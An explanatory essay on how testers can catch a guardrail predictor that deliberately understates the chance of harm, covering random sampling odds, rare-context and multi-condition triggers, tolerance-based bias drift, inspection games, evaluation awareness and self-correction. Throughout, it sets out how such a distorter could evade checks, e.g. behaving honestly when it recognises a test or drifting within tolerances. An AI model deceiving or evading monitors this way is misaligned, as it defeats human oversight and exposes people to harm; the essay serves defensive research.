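If a single error is enough for the distorter, random testing is nearly useless. The tester would have to check 95% of all queries to have a 95% chance of including the error, and 3,000 tests would include it only 0.03% of the time.

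A set can also include a false judgment without revealing it. If only one in ten sets built around a false judgment shows a gap, the tester needs 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 for the 10,000-error harm.

The timing of the draws also matters, because critical replies might appear only after months of conversation, long after the pre-release tests have ended. A tester can sample throughout deployment instead, say one query in 3,333. If every false judgment sampled shows a gap, the tester has an even chance of catching the distorter within its first 2,300 false judgments, and a 78% chance within its first 5,000.

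### What the odds of 10^-20,000 assume

Bengio and colleagues use the chatbot example to show how unlikely training is to produce such a predictor by accident. If 1% of predictors with about the same training loss make any given one of the 10,000 errors in the dangerous direction, and the errors are independent, then the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem depends on the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, which nobody has measured.

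That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. If they had a common cause, such as a tendency to underrate slow harms, a predictor that made one of them would probably make most of the others, and the share could be close to 1%. A single network's errors may well have common causes, because the same weights produce all its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply in part that a broad bias would also affect many other answers and so tend to raise the training loss. Among predictors with the same loss, they expect only a few to have errors in the places that a particular harmful plan requires.

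Experiments can't verify a figure as small as 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones at similar levels of loss. But if developers trained 299 predictors and found none dangerous, they could rule out only a share of dangerous predictors above 1%.

Random testing works even if the errors aren't independent. If there are ten thousand false judgments, a random sample is as likely to include one when they all share a cause as when each has its own. Random testing is therefore still useful when errors share a cause, which is when the argument from odds is weakest. Neither method helps much when a single error is enough to cause the harm.

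### Bias in a rare context

A distorter could also answer almost every query honestly and shift its answers only under some rare condition z. This example and the next two use illustrative numbers, worked out from the rules of probability rather than taken from a published study.

Let z be "the user works at the Northfield laboratory". When z holds, the predictor's best estimate of the chance of harm is 0.5, but it answers 0.01. It answers everything else honestly. A tester who has never heard of Northfield asks about users in general and checks that

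P(harm) = P(z) × P(harm given z) + P(not z) × P(harm given not z).

If one user in 10,000 works there, the distortion changes the right-hand side by 0.0001 × 0.49, or 0.000049, which is too small for a check with any practical tolerance to detect.

Now suppose the context says that the user works at either Northfield or Southfield, with equal probability. The predictor's honest answers are 0.4 for this context and 0.3 for Southfield. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.155, which is 0.245 below the direct answer. This gap is 5,000 times as large as before, although the distortion is the same.

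The gap here is always 0.49 times the probability of z in the chosen context. With a tolerance of 0.01, the tester needs a context in which z has a probability of a little over 2%. The tester doesn't need to know what z is. They can take a logged conversation, leave out one detail, and ask for the chance of harm with the detail present, with it absent, and with it unstated. If the conversation has 50 details, 50 sets of these queries cover them all.

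A small gap can also be large on the log-odds scale if little else causes the harm. If the chance of harm outside z is 0.00001, the honest overall figure is 0.00006 and the distorted answers imply 0.000011, less than a fifth of that. But noise would hide the difference unless the predictor's tiny probabilities were accurate to a few parts in 100,000.

Rarity also makes the distortion harder for training to remove. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, answering 0.01 when the honest answer is 0.5 adds about 1.6 to the loss on that query. If Northfield queries carry a ten-thousandth of the training weight, the average loss rises by only 0.00016. The minimum weight that Bengio and colleagues give to safety-relevant queries helps only if z is less rare among those queries than among queries in general.

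The distorter can close the gap in the laboratory example by also answering 0.79 for Southfield, since the average of 0.01 and 0.79 is 0.4. The guardrail would then block users at Southfield for no good reason, and the 0.79 would have to be consistent with the distorter's other answers about Southfield. If the distorter made all of those consistent too, its bias would be coherent, and no linked set would reveal it.

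### How a tolerance lets bias build up

Leaving out one detail produces a large gap only if the distortion starts suddenly when that detail is present. A distorter could instead introduce the distortion gradually. For example, a chain of contexts could describe the user as a scientist, then a chemist, then a chemist who works on toxins, and so on, with each new detail true half the time. The predictor answers honestly for the broadest context and whenever a detail is absent, but its answers drift towards "safe" along the chain.

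Each check compares an answer with the average of two narrower answers, of which only one is distorted. If the broader answer is already off by d and the tolerance is 0.01, the distorted narrower answer can be off by as much as

2 × (d + 0.01)

without failing the check. Starting from zero, the limit goes to 0.02, then 0.06, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.62. After k steps it is 0.02 × (2^k − 1). So an honest answer of 0.70 could become 0.08 in five steps, and every check along the chain would pass.

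The most that the distorter can reach shrinks in proportion to the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.005 cuts it from 0.62 to 0.31. The tester can also check the narrowest context directly against the broadest. The narrowest makes up 1/32 of the broadest, so a distortion of 0.62 leaves a gap of 0.62/32, or 0.019, which fails at a tolerance of 0.01. If the tester adds such direct checks, the most that the distorter can reach in five steps is 0.01 × 32 = 0.32, which could still be more than enough to get an answer past a guardrail.

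### Averaging gaps with their signs

All five gaps in the chain above lean towards "safe", so the tester can look for the drift in their signed average, as in the earlier example of small shifts that add up.

With less noise than in that example, a few dozen gaps are enough. Suppose each gap varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average of 36 gaps then has a standard error of 0.02/√36, or 0.0033, which is a third of a lean of 0.01. A tester who raises an alarm when the average leans towards "safe" by more than 0.0067 would catch this lean 84% of the time and would raise a false alarm 2.3% of the time when there is no lean. With 144 gaps and an alarm at 0.005, the chances of missing the lean and of a false alarm both fall to about 0.1%.

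With noise of that size, the tester would also have to accept larger gaps in single sets. The answers could drift by 0.56 in only three steps with a tolerance of 0.04, so averaging is necessary.

A distorter could try to keep the average gap near zero by leaning one way early in the chain and the other way later. Early gaps affect the last answer more, because every later step doubles their effect. If the five gaps are 0.01, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.01, they average zero, but the last answer is off by 0.42. The tester should therefore use many chains and average the gaps at each step separately.

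Averaging is also less effective if most of the gaps come from places without bias. If only one gap in ten contains the lean of 0.01, the overall lean is 0.001, and the tester needs 3,600 gaps to detect it as clearly as before. Averaging within a topic, or asking the same few sets in many wordings, works best.

Finally, some leans, like the small ones that Potash found, don't come from a distorter, so a tester should compare chains about harm with similar chains about harmless subjects. Because both averages are noisy, this takes about 72 gaps of each kind instead of 36.

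### Triggers with many conditions

A covering array is guaranteed to include every combination of up to t conditions, so a distorter can escape the guarantee with a trigger that needs more than t. If the trigger needs 30 yes-or-no conditions, only about one in a billion contexts would contain it when each condition is set by coin toss.

But a trigger also has to come up often enough in deployment to cause the harm. If the harm requires 10,000 false judgments among 10 million queries, the trigger must appear in at least one deployed query in 1,000, however many conditions it has. Random draws from those queries will include it at the same rate, so 3,000 draws are again enough for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A large enough sample of real queries can therefore include long triggers that a tester's invented contexts would miss.

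Leaving out one detail also works on long triggers. If a logged conversation meets all 30 conditions and the tester leaves one of them unstated, a distorter that needs all 30 gives its honest answer, which doesn't fit its answer to the original conversation. This avoids the problem that searches have with sudden triggers, because the tester starts from a conversation that already contains the trigger.

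Triggers that no log contains are harder to test for. A distorter might respond only to mentions of an event that hasn't happened yet. Testers can write conversations set in the future, but they have to guess the event. A person might also plant a trigger and supply it later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can give it a hidden trigger that no efficient test will detect.

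That result doesn't cover every way of planting a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers hidden conditions planted only through the labels on a network's training examples. If the network can learn such a condition, so can a defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no trigger that worked for the attacker but had a condition the defender couldn't learn.

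The defender needs examples of the trigger taking effect, and a tester who has seen no failures has none. After finding a few failures, the tester can train a small network to distinguish them from passes, use it to find similar conversations in the logs, and test those next.

### Keeping the draw secret

A distorter might also anticipate the tests. Its training data probably includes papers on coherence testing and may include public pools of linked sets, which it could learn to answer honestly.

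The remedy is to draw the sets at random after training has finished and keep the draw secret until the test is over. Nothing in the network can then depend on which sets the tester picked. The tester can still publish the rule for drawing them. The 3/N limit holds however clever the distorter is, provided the predictor gives the same answers in the test as it would in deployment. Secrecy can't guarantee this, because the predictor may still recognise that it is being tested.

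### How often to test an opponent

Game theorists have studied a similar problem with human opponents. In an *inspection game*, an inspector with limited resources tries to get someone to follow the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, including cases where the other side can manipulate the data the inspector sees.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why, in the simplest version, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. If the inspector never inspects, people gain by breaking the rules. If people always break the rules, the inspector gains by inspecting, but then people gain by obeying, which makes inspections a waste.

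In a small example for a guardrail query, the tester loses 1 unit by running a test. It loses 20 in all if it catches a distortion, including the test and the retraining, and 100 if it misses one. The distorter gains 1 if the tester misses the distortion and loses 9 if the tester catches it.

| | Predictor answers honestly | Predictor distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Tester tests the query | tester −1, distorter 0 | tester −20, distorter −9 |
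| Tester doesn't test it | tester 0, distorter 0 | tester −100, distorter +1 |

If the tester tests a share p of queries, the distorter gains (1 − p) − 9p on average from a distortion. At p = 0.1 this is zero, the same as it gains from answering honestly. If the distorter distorts one query in 81, the tester has no reason to test more or less often. These two rates are stable when each side chooses without knowing the other's plan, and the tester then loses 1.23 per query on average.

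The tester does much better by announcing the rate and sticking to it. If the distorter knows that slightly more than 10% of queries will be tested, it loses on average by distorting, so its best reply is to answer honestly every time. The tester's only loss is then from testing, about 0.10 per query. Von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that this holds for a class of such games. The inspector announces the probability and uses a device such as a roulette wheel to decide each case, so that others can verify the rate but can't predict the next inspection.

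For other payoffs, the rate to exceed is

gain ÷ (gain + penalty),

divided by the chance that a test of a distorted answer shows a gap. If only half of such tests show one, the 10% becomes 20%. If a single success is worth 100 times as much to the distorter as getting caught would cost it, even perfect tests must cover more than 99% of queries. This is the one-error harm again, and random testing does no better against it here.

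Von Stengel also studies inspectors who can make only a few inspections. Suppose a deployment lasts three months, the tester can run only one full audit, and the distorter loses as much from being caught as it gains from one success. The tester's best plan is to audit in the first month with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/3 if the audit is still unused, and in the third if it is still unused then. A distorter that knows this plan answers honestly until the audit is over and then distorts. Half the time, the audit comes in the first or second month and leaves the distorter at least a month without supervision.

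The plan depends only on the months and audits remaining, so the tester doesn't have to know whether an undetected distortion has already happened. But it is safer never to run out of tests, which the tester can do by spreading the same budget over a small random share of every day's queries. Distortion then risks detection whenever it happens.

This analysis treats the predictor as an opponent that weighs gains against losses, which is a worst case. A predictor with no goals has no payoffs to weigh, and announcing a testing rate won't remove a bias that arose in a network by accident. In those cases, the rate only determines how soon the tester finds the bias.

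### What a single query gives away

Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be *stateless*, which means that it keeps no record from one query to the next. It has no access to whether someone asked for the opposite statement a minute ago, or to how many tests it has had. It could therefore recognise a test only from the text of the query.

That text can still contain plenty of clues. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

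These figures come from asking the models directly, so Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from any company's traffic.

Recognition this good would make random testing harder but still possible. If the models' ratings of tests and of real queries follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 0.89 can spot 54% of tests while mistaking 5% of real queries for tests. If a distorter then answered honestly whenever it suspected a test, the tester in the chatbot example would need about 6,100 tests instead of 3,000. If it could spot 99% of tests while mistaking the same 5% of real queries, the tester would need nearly 300,000.

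Recognising a test helps a distorter much less when the set is built around a logged query. Suppose the predictor once gave the guardrail a distorted answer, and the tester repeats that query word for word. A stateless predictor cannot tell the copy from the original, so apart from noise it must give the same false answer. The other queries in the set are new, and the predictor may well recognise them as part of a test. But if it answers them honestly, that creates a gap between them and the false answer. To pass, it would have to distort those answers too, by the right amounts, for whichever links the tester chose.

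The usual way to cheat on a test, behaving well only while it lasts, fails here. A distorter can keep a false answer consistent with its answer about the opposite statement with one subtraction, but to keep it consistent with a long list of possible causes and steps leading to the harm, it would have to be almost fully coherent.

The copy has to be exact for this argument to work. If the software adds the current date to each query, the tester must restore the original date. The Scientist AI design also allows the context of a harm query to include a history of earlier queries, which would give a stateless predictor a form of memory. The tester then has to copy that history too.

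Real conversations can also carry traces of the model that took part in them. In the study by Li and colleagues, models rated conversations with Claude's replies as more like real use than those with replies from GPT or Gemini models. The difference persisted after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. Queries from the tested predictor's own deployment are therefore safer than queries taken from another system.

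### Working out an answer without asking for it

A tester could try to make distorted answers harmless instead of looking for them. In *self-correction*, the tester never asks the suspect question, but works out its answer from the answers to other questions chosen at random. The idea comes from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, who also devised the linearity test. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a two-step procedure in which the user first tests a program and, if it passes, can correct its remaining errors.

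Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. Take sums that wrap round at 100, and suppose we want 27 + 35. Pick a random number, say 64, and then:

1. Ask for 27 + 64, which is 91.
2. Ask for 35 − 64, which wraps round to 71.
3. Ask for 91 + 71, which wraps round to 62.

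The 64 cancels out, so the answer is 62. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers makes the most common answer very reliable.

The example works only if errors fall at random, because a saboteur could corrupt every sum that includes 27. Functions that satisfy the rule in the linearity test, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), allow a stronger version, because f(x) must equal f(x + r) + f(r) for any string of bits r. If r is uniformly random, so is x + r, and neither query alone reveals x. If a saboteur corrupts 5% of the function's values, including f(x), each attempt to recover f(x) with a new random r is wrong at most 10% of the time, and a majority vote over 21 attempts is wrong less than twice in a million.

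Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to machine-learning models that may contain hidden triggers. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of their methods assumes the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers. To get a safe answer for a suspect input, the method finds two other inputs on a straight line with it, each of which looks like an ordinary random input. It asks the model about those two and extrapolates the answers along the line to the suspect input. It repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the results.

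The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the method needs no examples with known answers. But extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, when n is 1,000, the model must be accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs to correct an answer to within 0.1. A refined version does better if the noise in the true answers is harmless. Other versions work for polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

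They also explain why it isn't enough to ask about inputs close to the suspect one, as the established defence randomised smoothing does. Someone who targets an input can corrupt its whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy. For a tester using linked queries, that neighbourhood includes paraphrases. Asking about a toxin in ten different wordings and averaging the answers removes noise, but a distorter that responds to the toxin will shift all ten answers.

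### Why this is hard with probabilities

The defence by Goldwasser and colleagues makes no security assumption about the model, but it does assume that the true answers follow a suitable pattern. Nobody has shown that the chance of harm from releasing a text is close to a linear function or a polynomial of anything a tester could vary. The defence also requires the model to be accurate on average. That is easy to check with a few known answers, but most harm queries have no known answers.

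The larger obstacle is that statements have no equivalent of adding a random r. To hide the question "will releasing this recipe cause serious harm?", the tester would need to turn it into several questions that each look like a randomly chosen question but whose answers together determine the answer to the original. The rules of probability link the original question to its opposite, to its causes and to broader versions of it. Almost all of these linked questions are still about the recipe, so a distorter that responds to the subject can shift their answers too.

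A weaker form of self-correction is still possible. In the laboratory example, the tester can ignore the direct answer for Northfield and work it out from the other two. If the chance of harm is 0.4 for a user at one of the two laboratories and 0.3 for a user at Southfield, it must be

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

for Northfield, where the predictor reported 0.01. If each of those two answers is off by up to 0.01, the result is off by up to 0.03. This works only in contexts where Northfield is reasonably likely. Among users in general, where it has a probability of 0.0001, an error of 0.00001 in the overall chance of harm would shift the result by 0.1.

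A guardrail could do the same by computing each harm estimate along several randomly chosen routes and acting on the highest. A distorter would then have to shift every route to get a dangerous answer released. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. With ten routes and noise of 0.02, it would exceed the true chance by about 0.03 on average, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would block almost everything. Acting on the median would avoid most of that problem, but the distorter would then have to shift only about half of the routes.
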